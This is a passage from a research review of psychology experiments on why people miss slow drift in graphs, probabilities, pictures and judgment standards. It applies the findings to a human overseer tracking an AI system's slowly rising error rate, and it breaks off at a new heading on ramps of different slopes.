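Witt and Warden (2021), in *Better sensitivity to linear and nonlinear trends with position than with color*, tested much slower trends. They simulated temperature records of 100 observations, and 57 participants judged whether each record was rising or falling. The straight trends moved by only 0.0125σ to 0.025σ per observation, where σ is the standard deviation of the random noise alone. Other trends started slowly and accelerated. Witt and Warden call these exponential, although the formula raises time to the second or fourth power. Some records contained regular cycles.

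Each record appeared once as a line graph and once as a strip of colours running from blue for cold to red for hot. Sensitivity was 18% lower with the strips. With line graphs, sensitivity was higher for more sharply curved trends, because most of the change came near the end. More noise reduced sensitivity with both formats.

The difference between the first and last quarters of a record predicted people's answers better than the other comparisons Witt and Warden tried. Comparing the first three months with the last three in the same way would show the rise in the overseer's error rates.

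Participants also leaned towards answering "increasing" when judging line graphs. They did the same with records that the experimenters had simulated without a trend, where chance alone had produced a slight slope. But all the graphs were supposed to show temperature, so beliefs about global warming may explain the bias. Colour strips are popular for showing climate change, but *Know Your Stripes?* found no evidence that they made viewers' knowledge of past or predicted temperatures more accurate.

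Format can also affect how people continue a trend. In an experiment led by the psychologist Stian Reimers and reported by ScienceAlert, people made lower forecasts from bar charts than from lines or unconnected points showing the same data. For exponential growth, *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that a linear scale could mislead people about the future, while a logarithmic scale led to more errors in describing the graph. A short lesson reduced both problems. For graphs of data before and after an intervention, *Creating effective interrupted time series graphs* recommends drawing the fitted trend lines so that readers can easily see changes in level and slope.

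### Forecasts that flatten a trend

People who can see a trend may still expect it to weaken. In many earlier experiments, people forecast values below rising trends and above falling ones, a pattern known as trend damping. An overseer who did this could see that an error rate was rising and still underestimate how high it would go.

Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, compared three explanations. People might start from the last observation and adjust too little for the trend. They might drift towards the average of the trends they had seen during the experiment. Or they might have learned from experience that real growth usually slows, as it does when a population runs short of food.

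The analysis of the first experiment included forecasts from 662 people, who each saw graphs of 50 sales figures and predicted the next eight. They flattened most of the steeper curves but predicted too much further growth for curves that were already levelling off. Too little adjustment cannot explain the second error. Both errors were larger when the data were noisier.

The second experiment used straight lines with slopes from 0.6 to 6.2 screen pixels per observation. People flattened the steepest lines and exaggerated the shallowest. They also gave steeper forecasts for the same line when the other lines in their set were steep. This influence cannot fully explain the errors, because in a third experiment each person saw only one graph, and people still flattened straight and accelerating trends and overestimated trends that were levelling off.

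Harvey and Reimers conclude that people adjust trends towards the kind of growth they know from experience. This can be sensible, and they cite a study of 1,001 real series in which damping the trend made longer-range statistical forecasts more accurate. The habit is riskier when the cause of a drift is unlikely to weaken, as with a machine part that wears faster as it loosens.

In the second experiment, people predicted that the shallowest line would rise faster than it did. That line rose by 0.06σ per observation in the noisier condition, close to the rates in the earlier examples, so the results do not show that people underestimate slow drift in particular. The finding may depend on the steeper lines in the same set. The one-graph experiment cannot rule this out, because its only straight trend was steep.

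### Noticing a trend without being asked about it

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers told people to look for a change or continue a trend. Harold, Coventry and colleagues (2015), in *Making Sense of Time-Series Data*, gave no such hint. They showed 12 students a graph of spring snow cover in the Northern Hemisphere from 1922 to 2012, which varies a lot from year to year but declines overall. The students looked at it for 15 seconds and then, with the graph still in front of them, described what they thought it was meant to show.

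Only five students mentioned the decline over the whole period. Seven mentioned no decline at all, and five of those seven described the short-term ups and downs. The pilot was small, and some students may have seen the decline without thinking it worth mentioning. Still, it suggests that people can overlook a trend in a complete graph when asked an open question, and it supports the claim that people are poor at noticing drift better than the up-or-down experiments do.

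Harold and colleagues then tested a written warning that short-term fluctuations can hide a long-term trend. Participants studied a graph of 17 observations and had to say whether the next graph was the same. Sometimes the experimenters had tilted the line by two degrees, and sometimes they had kept the slope but made the peaks and troughs larger. Among the 34 people analysed, those who had no warning were worse at noticing a change in slope (d′ = 0.25) than a change in the peaks and troughs (d′ = 0.67). Those who had read the warning did about equally well on both (0.50 and 0.48), and the warning's effect showed no sign of fading during the session of about an hour.

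Even with the warning, sensitivity was far lower than in the flood-monitoring experiments. The tilt was small, and participants had to compare the second graph with their memory of the first. Someone who receives a new chart each month without the earlier ones also has to compare from memory.

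## Experiments in which data arrive one observation at a time

When observations arrive one at a time and then disappear, the observer has to remember or summarise the earlier ones, and the summary may shift as the data change. Psychologists have mostly studied this with coloured balls or rings that a computer draws from a hidden container. In some experiments people judge whether the container has changed, and in others they keep a running estimate of what it holds.

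Except for one forecasting study, the experiments below on judging whether a regime shift has happened used only sudden changes, so applying their results to slow ramps is extrapolation. Some of the experiments on running estimates used smooth change.

### Coloured balls and system neglect

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, had 40 people watch a computer draw red and blue balls. Each run of ten draws began with an urn that held mostly red balls. Before every draw, the computer had a fixed chance of switching to a mostly blue urn for the rest of the run. After each draw, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened.

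Participants knew the contents of both urns and the chance of a switch between them, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw. A blue ball was 1.5 times as likely after the switch as before it when the urns were most similar (60% red against 40% red), and nine times as likely when they were most different (90% against 10%).

With this information, Bayes' rule gives the correct answer after every draw. Let p be the probability, after the previous draw, that the switch has happened. Let q be the chance of a switch per draw, and d the number of times likelier a blue ball is after the switch. The observer first allows for the chance that the switch has happened since the previous draw:

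r = p + (1 − p)q

If the next ball is blue, the odds that the switch has happened are then

d × r / (1 − r)

Suppose q is 5% and d is 3. Before the first draw, p is 0, so r is 0.05. A blue ball makes the odds 3 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.158, or a probability of 13.6%. For the second draw, r is 0.136 + 0.864 × 0.05 = 0.18. Another blue ball makes the odds 0.66 and the probability 39.6%. A third blue ball would raise the probability to 69%, while a red ball instead would lower it to 20%.

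After a run that starts with two blue balls, the correct probability of a switch can be very different in other settings, as the table shows.

| How much likelier blue is after the switch | 5% chance of a switch per draw | 20% chance of a switch per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 17% | 52% |
| 3 times | 40% | 78% |
| 9 times | 83% | 96% |

Someone who answered 60% every time would overreact badly in the top left of the table and underreact badly in the bottom right. Massey and Wu predicted a milder version of this error, which they call system neglect. People respond mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them. They should therefore be most likely to overreact when signals are noisy and change is rare, and most likely to underreact when signals are clear and change is common.

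The answers fitted this pattern. After a blue ball, participants typically raised their estimate by about 8 percentage points, when the correct increase under Bayes' rule was 16. The shortfall was about 11 points in the setting with the clearest signals and the most frequent switches, and 3 points in the setting with the noisiest signals and the rarest switches. A model fitted to the answers suggests that people treated signals with strengths of 1.5, 3 and 9 as if their strengths were about 2.1, 2.8 and 5.5.

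A second experiment tested whether careless or cautious answers had produced the pattern. Massey and Wu chose sequences so that the correct final answer was nearly the same in different settings. For example, a striking run of blue balls from similar urns might justify the same probability as a less striking run from very different urns. Participants still gave higher answers when the sequence was striking and the urns were similar, and 29 of the 32 leaned in the predicted direction.

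System neglect predicts where people will react more or less, but not whether they will be too slow or too quick overall. In the first experiment they underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings. In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball instead of stating a probability. On balance they overreacted, changing their prediction on 16% of draws, compared with 11% for someone following Bayes' rule. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state probabilities start from their last answer and adjust it too little, whereas people who predict a colour can only keep their prediction or switch it.

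In that third experiment, students in the noisiest and most stable setting first predicted blue when the true probability that a switch had occurred was, on average, 11%. In the clearest and least stable setting, the average was 90%. Random guesses could explain part of this gap, because the true probability seldom gets high in the noisy setting and rises in large jumps in the clear one. Still, an overseer who reported a change whenever its probability reached 11% would be wrong about eight times out of nine.

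### What system neglect implies for a ramp

In the urn task, the signal strength stays the same after the switch, but on a ramp it grows. In the overseer's record described earlier, the error rate rises from 2% to 6% over a year. An output is 1.5 times as likely to be wrong at the end of March as at the start of January, and three times as likely at the end of December. An overseer who reacted to every error in the same way would tend to overreact early in the year, causing false alarms, and underreact later, adding to the detection delay.

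A 2011 forecasting experiment by Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen comes closest to testing this. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) reports that the experiment found system neglect when people forecast a series of numbers that changed continuously. This makes it less likely that the pattern depends on urns and sudden switches. But forecasters only have to predict the next number, and they can do that well without ever saying that something has gone wrong.

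Unlike participants in the urn experiments, people who monitor real processes also aren't told how often the process drifts or how fast. Massey and Wu's participants neglected numbers that were on the screen throughout each run, so people seem unlikely to do better when they have to work the numbers out themselves.

### Is it really neglect?

Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner and found the same pattern. People who gave too little weight to the chance of a switch were not especially likely to give too little weight to the strength of the signals. The two sensitivities were also related to activity in different parts of the brain. An overseer might therefore judge the noise in a record well and still misjudge how often real changes occur.

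In a review that the journal *eLife* published with Wang and colleagues' article, one reviewer accepted that people distinguish too little between settings but doubted the explanation. When the true chance of a switch was 1%, 5% or 10%, participants behaved as if it were 3.7%, 5.2% or 6.9%. The reviewer pointed out that this would happen if people pulled every number towards the average of those they had seen during the experiment. People might also avoid stating extreme probabilities, or have trouble with probabilities given as numbers.

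Wang and colleagues replied that the 2005 experiments had already addressed most of this criticism. The matched sequences make a general reluctance to give extreme answers unlikely as an explanation, and the students who predicted colours did not have to state probabilities. Neither point rules out a pull towards the average, since those participants also saw many settings.

Li and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence on that point because each participant saw only one setting and so had no others to average. The pattern still appeared, though it was somewhat weaker than in 2005. Averaging across settings may explain some of the original effect, but probably not all of it. Participants could still have brought a general idea of how often things change from outside the laboratory. The practical result for an overseer would be much the same, because that idea may be wrong for the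 process being watched.

### Whether practice and feedback help

Li and colleagues tested whether people would learn to avoid system neglect, given a fair chance. They assigned 240 students to 12 settings, 20 to each. Each student completed 20 runs of ten draws in their assigned setting and found out after each run whether the switch had happened and when. Students earned more money for more accurate probabilities.

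Students earned $11.05 on average, while someone following Bayes' rule would have earned $12.95 and someone who always answered 50% would have earned $8.00. Experience helped only a little. Earnings rose slightly during the session, but relative to what someone following Bayes' rule would have earned on the same draws, students did not improve reliably overall, and only 55% of them showed any upward trend. Students did improve reliably in three of the four settings with the clearest signals. System neglect was strongest in the first four runs but still clear in the last four, where 40 of 48 comparisons between settings went in the predicted direction.

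To explain the differences between settings, Li and colleagues used a simple rule that comes close to Bayes' rule in this task. A person adds a fixed amount to the stated probability after each blue ball and usually subtracts a fixed amount after each red ball. The best amount to add was 5 percentage points in the setting with the noisiest signals and rarest switches, and 58 points in the setting with the clearest signals and most frequent switches.

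A student who tried to learn these amounts from feedback could easily be misled by a single run. Li and colleagues worked out which amounts would have earned the most on one run, then applied them to the other runs in the same setting. In a setting with clear signals and rare switches, the best amounts for one run averaged 76 cents on the others, out of a possible 80. In a setting with less clear signals, the best amounts for one run averaged 22 cents on the others and in one case lost 64 cents. Students improved more in settings where the amounts that worked best on one run also worked well on the others.

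These results suggest that overseers may not learn to spot slow drift through experience alone. The students in Li and colleagues' study got prompt, unambiguous feedback but still learned little when the signals were noisy. An overseer whose records each cover a year would need 20 years to complete as many runs, and might never find out exactly when a drift began.

Li and colleagues suggest keeping better records and judging several cases together, because averaging over many runs makes feedback more consistent. They also suggest rules that limit how freely people can react to every fluctuation. A control chart does much of this automatically.

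### Estimates that stay put and then jump

An overseer usually wants to know the current error rate as well as whether it has changed. In *The perception of probability* (2014), Gallistel and colleagues studied how people track such a rate. Participants drew thousands of red and green circles from a box on a computer screen and used a slider to estimate the proportion of green circles in the box. From time to time, the computer secretly replaced the box with one that had a different proportion.

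The estimates were accurate and responded quickly to the changes. But participants did not adjust the slider after every draw. They sometimes left it alone for more than 100 draws, and then moved it by a large or small amount. They also had a button for reporting that the box had changed, and another for taking a report back. Some took a report back after seeing more draws, which suggests that they remembered something about the earlier sequence.

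Gallistel and colleagues explained this with a model based on the principle "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". In the model, an observer keeps an estimate of the proportion until the draws since the last known change make it implausible. The observer then decides whether the old estimate came from too few draws, the last reported change was a mistake, or the box has changed again. The observer also keeps a record of when the box changed and what the proportion was after each change.

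All the changes in the 2014 experiment were sudden, so participants' responses may just have followed the pattern of the changes they saw. Ricci and Gallistel (2017), in *Accurate step-hold tracking of smoothly varying periodic and aperiodic probability*, tested this with smooth changes. Nine people each made about 10,000 draws. For four of them, the proportion of green rose and fell between 0 and 100% in a regular wave that repeated every 200 draws. For the other five, it stayed level for long stretches and moved gradually in between.

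The wave is a reasonable stand-in for a slow ramp. A full rise took 100 draws. At its steepest, the proportion changed by about 0.016 per draw, and the standard deviation of a single draw at that point was 0.5. This is a drift of about 0.03σ per draw, slightly slower than the rise in the overseer's error rate.

All nine participants still held their estimates steady and then changed them abruptly. Those who watched the wave moved the slider about every 13 draws on average, and the others about every 29. The longest anyone went without moving it was 711 draws. Ricci and Gallistel conclude that this pattern is part of how people perceive probability, not a strategy they adopt when the true probability changes abruptly.

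If people keep an estimate fixed until they notice that it no longer fits the data, they have some protection against drift. When the data change steadily, the gap between the estimate and the data keeps growing until they notice it. Under a delta rule, which moves the estimate part of the way toward each new observation, the gap soon stops growing. The protection is weakest just after people revise their estimate, because the new estimate becomes the baseline. An overseer who has made ten small upward adjustments has noticed ten small changes, but has to remember the original level to see how far the process has moved.

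### When people do not know that the process can change

Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, tried to reproduce the result with the same wave and could not. They split 30 participants into two groups, and the group that saw this wave had an average error of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who left the slider at 50% throughout would have had an error of 0.32. The other group saw a slower wave, with a cycle every 500 draws, and had an average error of 0.25. Some participants changed their estimates often and showed no staircase.

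When Forsgren and colleagues reread the earlier papers, they saw that participants in those experiments, unlike their own, had known that the proportion would or might change. They also noticed that changing an estimate in the earlier experiments took more effort than repeating it, because participants had to drag the slider and then click a separate button instead of clicking once.

The researchers tested both explanations with 60 new participants, using the slower wave and, in most cases, paying for accuracy. They told half the participants in advance that the contents of the box might change after any draw. For half of each group, the slider moved with the mouse, so giving a new answer took hardly any more effort than repeating the old one.

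| What participants knew | Effort to change an answer | Average error | Average draws between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about change | Low | 0.28 | 7.9 |
| Nothing about change | High | 0.31 | 39.6 |
| The box might change | Low | 0.26 | 5.0 |
| The box might change | High | 0.16 | 10.1 |

Only the last group resembled Ricci and Gallistel's participants, whose average error with the wave was also 0.16, with 12 draws between changes. The group that knew nothing about change and needed effort to change an answer held its answers longest on average, though two people who hardly ever moved the slider raised that average considerably. Staircases are therefore fairly common when changing an answer takes effort, but accurate staircases appeared only when people also knew that the box might change.

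The errors in the other three groups are large. Someone who answered 0% or 100% after every draw, depending only on the colour of the latest ring, would have had an average error of 0.25. On average, participants' estimates in these groups were no closer to the truth, though this doesn't mean they used such a crude method.

Forsgren and colleagues attribute only 13% to 20% of the error to estimates that lagged behind the wave, and 5% to 14% to changing the estimate too seldom. The rest had other causes, which they do not separate. Although lagging behind a ramp is a problem in theory, it was not the main reason these people misjudged a slowly changing level.

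Forsgren and colleagues also question whether a motionless slider means that a person's estimate hasn't changed. In earlier work, they found that a model in which people update a private estimate continually, but report it only when it has moved far enough, explained the existing data better than a model of the kind Gallistel proposed. Gallistel and colleagues had argued against simple reluctance to move the slider as an explanation, because very small adjustments were the most frequent in their data. But in the new experiment, making it easier to answer cut the average time between changes by half or more, which shows that effort affects how often people change their answers.

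The disagreement matters for slow ramps because the two accounts differ over what people remember. If people keep a list of past changes, they should be able to say what the level was some time ago. If they continually update a private estimate, the new level may replace the old one in memory. Forsgren and colleagues speculate that people never store these moment-to-moment estimates in long-term memory and keep only a rough belief about how the process behaves. If so, an overseer could judge the current error rate accurately without clearly remembering that it used to be lower.

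### Following a drift without noticing it

A person's running estimate can closely follow a drift that the person never notices. In *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments*, Norton, Fleming and colleagues (2017) asked people to sort tilted ellipses into two overlapping categories. In one version, participants first turned a line on the screen to show where they would draw the boundary, then saw an ellipse and learned its category.

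In one experiment, the average tilt of each category drifted a little at random after every trial. People's boundaries followed the drift with a delay of one to four trials, which is good performance for a sorting task. But the participants had no reason to report that the categories had moved, and a boundary that moves with the categories removes the mismatch that might have drawn attention to the change. The drift also had no fixed direction, so people had no steady trend to notice.

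People relied on recent examples even when the categories did not change, although an observer should then give old and new examples equal weight. Of the five models that Norton and colleagues compared in that condition, the best on average was a moving average that gives more weight to recent observations. This suggests that people may use a moving baseline by default, even after a lot of practice with a process that never changes.

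Two of the wave experiments offer some evidence on whether people notice a gradual change they have been following. All four people who watched Ricci and Gallistel's wave said afterwards, without prompting, that the proportion had gone up and down regularly. They had known from the start that it would change, and had seen about 45 cycles. In the final session the proportion stayed at 50%, but two of the four kept varying their estimates widely.

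Forsgren and colleagues asked their 60 participants to draw how the proportion had changed. It had moved in a wave, completing four full cycles between 0 and 100%, and half the participants had known that the box might change. About 35 drew something that went up and down, but they had trouble with how far the proportion had moved and how long each cycle had taken. Of the rest, at least one drew a straight line and some seem to have misunderstood the request, so the drawings are only rough evidence.

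## Experiments on slowly changing scenes and slowly moving standards

In the experiments with balls and ellipses, noise could always explain part of a failure to notice change. Experiments on slowly changing pictures rule out that explanation, because one part of the picture ends up plainly different with nothing hiding it, and many people still miss it. Other experiments examine the standards people apply to each new item, which can shift as the items change.

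### Searching for a slow change in a picture

Psychologists call the failure to notice a large, visible change "change blindness". Early experiments always hid the change behind a brief interruption, such as a blank screen or a cut in a film. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, removed the interruption. They made 12-second films in which one photograph dissolved into another that differed in a single object, such as a chimney fading from a house. Eleven people watched the films, knowing that an object would appear or disappear, and then clicked where they thought the change was. Another 13 people saw the first photograph for about 11 seconds, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the second photograph.

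People found 64% of the gradual object changes and 57% of those made during the blank screen, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Simons and colleagues suspected that people had noticed some of the fading objects because they looked odd, as a half-transparent chimney does. A colour change has no odd halfway stage, so they used colour changes in a second experiment, with 12 people in each group. This time people found fewer of the gradual changes, 31% against 41% for those made during the blank screen, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049).

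Some of these successes were lucky guesses. People who saw only one photograph of each pair guessed what might change, and they clicked in the right place for 16% of the object changes and 20% of the colour changes. If the people who watched the gradual changes guessed equally well when they missed one, they noticed about 57% of the object changes and 14% of the colour changes.

David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006), in *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, used photographs of three actors, one of whom slowly changed expression. Faces attract attention, and the changes covered more of the picture than those in the earlier experiments, but people noticed only 15% of them. They noticed about three times as many when the expression changed during a blank screen. An answer counted only if people clicked in the right place, described the change, and didn't call their answer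 a guess.

Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment, reported in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*. They analysed answers from 923 people who each watched one 20-second cartoon film online. In each film, a large object near the centre, such as a car, changed colour over 16 seconds, and there were also one to three quick changes. The researchers told people to look for changes but not that any would be slow. People reported 44% of the quick changes and 12% of the slow ones. They hardly ever noticed a slow change between similar colours, such as yellow and orange.

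The table compares these results with how often people noticed the same kinds of change when they happened suddenly or within about a second.

| What changed | Sudden or quick | Across a blank screen | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object appeared or disappeared | 97% | 57% | 64% |
| An object's colour | 92% | 41% | 31% |
| A facial expression | 84% | about three times the gradual rate | 15% |
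| A large central area, yellow to orange (three films) | nearly 80% | not tested | 0% |

The quick changes in the cartoon films might have distracted people from the slow ones. To check, Frey and colleagues showed each of 58 people three films, each with one slow change and no quick ones. People noticed 4 of the 174 changes.

### Why people miss it

A sudden change produces a transient, a brief flicker at one spot that draws the eye automatically. A 12-second fade spreads the same change over 144 frames, so each frame differs from the one before by less than 1% of the total change and no spot stands out. The change is still visible to anyone who is watching the right place.

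Simons and colleagues suggest that people also choose a poor strategy, not bothering to memorise the picture because they expect any visible change to catch their eye. With a blank screen, they know they will have to remember what came before it. One participant in a pilot study seems to have realised this. Partway through, she began studying the picture at the start of each film and then closing her eyes until the end.

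Looking in the wrong place does not fully explain the failure. In one version of the cartoon experiment, a mark at the centre of the screen told people where to look at the beginning and end of each film, close to the area that changed colour. Of 50 people who watched five films each, one person noticed one slow change. (The researchers had picked films in which nobody had noticed the change before.)

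The failure also seems to involve memory, which matters more for slow monitoring. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) covered the coloured area as soon as the film ended, then showed it again. Its colour now came from the start, middle or end of the fade, or was very different. People said whether this colour matched the one they had seen just before the cover appeared. When the cover was plain grey, which disturbs visual memory very little, they could tell the final colour from the first. When it was a detailed cartoon, which wipes out short-lived visual memories, they accepted colours from the start, middle and end about equally often, but still mostly rejected the very different colour.

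The results suggest that people had a precise memory of the latest colour, which new frames kept overwriting, and a longer-lasting memory that was too coarse to tell yellow from orange. Even someone who compared the two memories might not have found the change. The precise memory is much like the moving baseline in the delta rule, because both stay close to the current value and keep no record of where the change began.

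Frey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Hollingworth and Henderson in which the viewpoint of a scene rotated gradually. People did not notice the rotation, but they did notice when the scene jumped back to the original view. By then, their idea of how the scene looked had shifted so much that they saw the original view as a change.

If coarse memory is the main problem, people should notice a slow fade between two very different colours. The first cartoon experiment gives this some support, since people noticed about 25% of the fades from blue to yellow and almost none from yellow to orange. But a fade between distant colours also changes faster, and some fades passed through a third colour that people could name, such as pink. Three quarters of people still missed the change from blue to yellow, so many may never have compared the end of the film with the beginning.

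### From seconds to weeks

When a drift takes weeks, an overseer sees the process only at intervals, perhaps once a week, with other work in between. The blank-screen condition is closer to this than the fade in one respect, because the overseer has to compare each look with a memory of the last. But the gap between looks is far longer, and there are many intermediate stages to overwrite that memory. If people can't remember a colour well enough to compare it after 16 seconds, they are unlikely to remember in December what January's outputs looked like.

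The overseer has some advantages over the people in these experiments. A chart of one error rate has only one line to watch, whereas a photograph can change anywhere, though a dashboard of 60 charts is more like the photograph. The overseer can also keep records and compare January's outputs side by side with December's. This turns a slow change into a sudden one, and people found sudden changes in the photographs more than 90% of the time. But real records are noisy, and nobody has told the overseer that something is definitely changing.

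Reluctance to report a change cannot explain the results with the photographs, because everyone had to click somewhere. In the cartoon films, people could say that they had noticed nothing, and some may have had a suspicion that they didn't report. In the last of the memory experiments, 308 people watched films without any slow colour change, and none reported one. This is consistent with people reporting a change only when they were fairly sure of it, so the very low detection rates in the cartoon films may understate what people could detect if pressed.

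Larger changes were no easier to find in the photographs, although the altered area ranged from 0.4% to 9.5% of the picture in the object experiment. On a chart, by contrast, the evidence of a ramp grows as the level rises. The photograph results suggest that when people miss a change because their attention is elsewhere, waiting for it to get bigger may not help much until something makes them look in the right place.

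### Standards that follow what people see

An overseer who looks in the right place must still decide whether each output is good enough, and the standard for that decision can change. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue half of the range. For some students, this share fell in stages to 6% between the 200th and 350th dots. These students began to call dots near the middle of the range blue, though they had earlier called them not blue. Students who saw a constant share of blue dots did not show this shift.

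The same thing happened with more complex judgments. In one experiment, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, students called neutral faces threatening more often. In another, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. An ambiguous proposal might involve giving people a plant that causes itching and telling them it is a remedy for itching.

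Levari and colleagues call this shift prevalence-induced concept change. It still occurred when they told students in advance that blue dots would become less common. Telling students to answer consistently did not reduce the shift, but also offering $10 to the five most consistent seems to have made it smaller. A later study found weaker shifts in older adults than in younger ones, for both colour and ethical judgments.

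One possible explanation is that people like to use both answer buttons fairly often, so they keep pressing "blue" after blue dots become rare. The warning and the prize should have weakened that habit, but they may not have removed it. Levari and colleagues favour an older idea, that people judge each thing by comparing it with the others they have seen.

Two theories make the comparison more exact. In Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, the neutral point is roughly an average of what a person has met before. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory makes a judgment depend partly on where an item lies between the extremes and partly on its rank among the items seen:

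judgment = w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (share of items that rank lower)

Both terms run from 0 to 1, and w is the weight given to the range. Suppose w is 0.5 and a person calls a dot blue when the judgment is above 0.5. Put the dots on a scale from 0 (most purple) to 100 (most blue), spread evenly within each half. When half the dots come from the blue half, the boundary is at 50. When only 6% come from the blue half, a dot at 35 is bluer than about 65% of the others, so the boundary moves down to 35. Someone who only compared each dot with the average would move the boundary further, to 28.

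Habituation can also make a problem seem normal, but it differs from a shift in standards. A person who has habituated to a warning light reacts to it less but would still call it a warning if asked. Researchers usually show habituation by repeating something until the response fades and then presenting something new. If the response comes back, tiredness cannot explain why it faded. The results of the dot, face and proposal experiments show that students' standards moved, but because the students had to classify every item, we can't tell whether they would otherwise have stopped reacting.

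### When problems become more common

The main result of these experiments was that the students became stricter as problems became rare. People sometimes cite the experiments to explain why nobody objects to a slow decline, but this result shows the opposite tendency. An overseer whose standard moved like this could keep reporting faults at the same rate while the process improved, and might never notice the improvement.

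People can also narrow a category when examples of it become more common, but this has been shown only for colour. In an experiment with 22 students, Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% for some of the students, who then became less likely to call dots from the middle of the purple-to-blue range blue. The researchers did not repeat this test with faces or research proposals. The claim that an overseer will tolerate more faults as faults become more common therefore rests on one small experiment and the general theory that people judge by comparison.

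A study of body weight is closer to everyday life. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, reports that the study found large changes in what women considered a normal weight when they saw too many thin bodies. But Svoboda and Metskas (2024), in *Report #11*, note that results for two of the original paper's hypotheses were non-significant, and argue that the paper should have discussed what this meant for its claims.

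The range-frequency formula suggests that the effect would depend on how a process gets worse. In the overseer's example, the share of faulty outputs rises from 2% to 6%. On a 100-point severity scale built like the colour scale, this would move the boundary by less than one point, because nearly everything the overseer sees is still fine. But if every output gets 10 points worse and the overseer forgets the older ones, the range and the ranks move together, so the boundary also moves 10 points and the outputs seem no worse than before. The moving boundary could therefore hide a general decline in quality but not a rise in the number of clear failures.

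The students judging dots became less ready to report what had been common, but other studies have found the opposite. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching images often miss rare targets, and in the graph experiments described earlier, students who had first seen many increases became more willing to report one. The difference may be that a graph either contains an increase or doesn't, so past frequency is useful evidence, while "blue" is a matter of degree. If so, an overseer who checks whether an AI system's sums are correct would be less likely to shift standards than one who rates its answers as good or poor.

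In principle, someone could easily test whether an overseer's standard has moved by mixing unlabelled outputs from January into December's sample and checking whether the overseer judges them as before. An overseer who has become more tolerant would pass some outputs that they marked as faulty in January.

### Whether small steps make misconduct acceptable

For many years, the best-known experiment on tolerance of gradual decline was in Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009). They asked 76 people to act as auditors. In each of 16 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, along with an estimate of its contents. To approve the estimate, they had to sign a statement saying they believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved. There was a 10% chance of a check, and anyone found to have approved a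 badly wrong estimate lost $5.

For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. The last six rounds were identical for everyone, but participants who had seen the slow rise approved 52% of the estimates in those rounds, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump. Participants had little financial reason to cheat, since approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and carried an expected penalty of 50 cents.

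The paper presents this as a slippery slope in ethical judgment, but participants may simply have become less sure how much was in the jar. Nobody told them whether their decisions had been right, and rising estimates could look like information about the contents. In a second experiment, 74 participants made their own estimates in the last four rounds. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after the slow rise and $10.23 after the jump, so their beliefs had moved, though not nearly as far as $14. Gino and Bazerman accept that a change in belief is part of the effect. People may also have wanted to be consistent. By the fourth round of the slow rise, the estimates were already 12% too high, so anyone who had kept approving them had signed several false statements before the last six rounds began.

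These explanations matter less now because Bazerman, one of the paper's two authors, no longer stands by its claims. In February 2025, he wrote on the website Many Co-Authors that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper and that it did not confirm the original results. The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data. Six of Gino's co-authors set up the site after Harvard University placed her on leave in June 2023 and asked for four articles to be retracted over concerns about data tampering, according to the site. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university.

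The approval rates of 52% and 24% are therefore not good evidence that people accept misconduct more readily when it grows slowly. The effect may still occur despite the failed replication, and accident investigations describe organisations that came to accept deviations over years. But the dot experiments don't support the idea that small steps have a special effect either. In one, Levari and colleagues cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% gradually for some students and all at once for others. By the end, both groups' idea of blue had shifted by about the same amount.

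## Simulator experiments with people monitoring machines

Machine operators usually know what is normal, because a gauge has a marked target and training teaches them how much the needle normally moves. The picture and dot experiments gave people no such information. Researchers have used simulators to study how people monitor machines since the 1960s, often with pilots, and a few of the experiments changed a reading slowly and steadily.

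### A model that adds up prediction errors

Eliezer Gai and Renwick Curry of MIT modelled how a person decides that an instrument has gone wrong. *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty* (Gai, 1975) gives the full model, and *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks* (Gai and Curry, 1976) gives a shorter version.

In the model, a person predicts each reading from the previous ones and from how the instrument normally behaves. The person then adds up the prediction errors, much as a cumulative sum chart adds up raw readings, and reports a fault when the total passes a threshold. Gai had first tried a simpler rule, in which people react to the size of the latest error, but the errors were not unusually large when people pressed the button.

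On a steady ramp, a delta-rule observer's errors soon stop growing. Gai's observer, however, is given the reading's normal level, which keeps pulling its prediction back, so its errors grow for as long as the ramp lasts.

If the level rises by s per second, the error after t seconds is about βst, where β is the share of the drift that the prediction fails to follow. Leaving out the noise and the CUSUM's allowance, the errors add up to ½βsT² after T seconds. If the person reports a fault when this total reaches a fixed threshold K, then

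T = √(2K / βs)

People should therefore take half as long to report a ramp four times as steep, and the level should have moved twice as far by then.

### Ramps of different slopes

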